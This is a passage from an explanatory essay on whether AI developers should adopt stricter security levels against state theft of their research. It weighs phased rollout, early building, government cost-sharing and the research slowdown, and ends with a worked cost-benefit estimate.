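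Supporters of stricter security have several replies.

**Developers can phase the measures in.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to cost little, and many developers may already have most of the measures these levels require. ISL3 causes noticeable friction, but defence contractors already work under similar rules. The severe restrictions begin at ISL4, and a developer can reserve them for its few most valuable ideas.

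**An AI developer should start building early**, because secure buildings and staff vetting take years to set up. An empty shielded office costs money but doesn't slow anyone down until the company starts using it. An early start also leaves time to fix practical problems. For instance, if researchers dislike giving up work from home, the company can try opening a secure office closer to where they live, whereas in an emergency it would probably ban home working. Military programmers already work on air-gapped networks. An AI developer can run its own coding models inside one, but it would have to bring in or replace many other online tools.

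The NSA's experience supports starting early. Three years after Snowden's leak, the agency still hadn't fully introduced two-person access to its data centres, although it had far more practice at secrecy than any AI company. This delay also makes the task force's goal of switching to SL5 within six months look optimistic, even for a developer whose buildings are ready.

**Governments could share the cost.** Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach a given security level, and having intelligence agencies test their defences. Nevo, who also worked on both RAND reports, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Public money would help with buildings and vetting, but it wouldn't recover the time researchers lose to approvals. Rules for all American developers would keep a careful one from falling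 behind the others, but not behind foreign rivals.

Neither side has much evidence about how strict security affects the speed of research. RAND's experts generally accepted that the strictest measures are costly and that strong attackers make them necessary, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justify the costs. Neither they nor Thiergart measured how much slower research would become, and her account of the workforce rests on informal impressions. The prediction that staff would leave is plausible but also untested.

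Whether security measures are worth the slowdown depends on how much they slow research and how much they reduce the chance of theft. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and security slows its research by 10 percent, so that it loses about 1.2 months of its lead each year. If a successful theft would eliminate the whole lead, the measures are worth the slowdown when they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points. If they slow research by 30 percent, they have to reduce it by more than 30 points. A developer could estimate the slowdown by trying the rules on one team for a few months. The chance of theft is much harder to estimate, because most attacks by states never become public.
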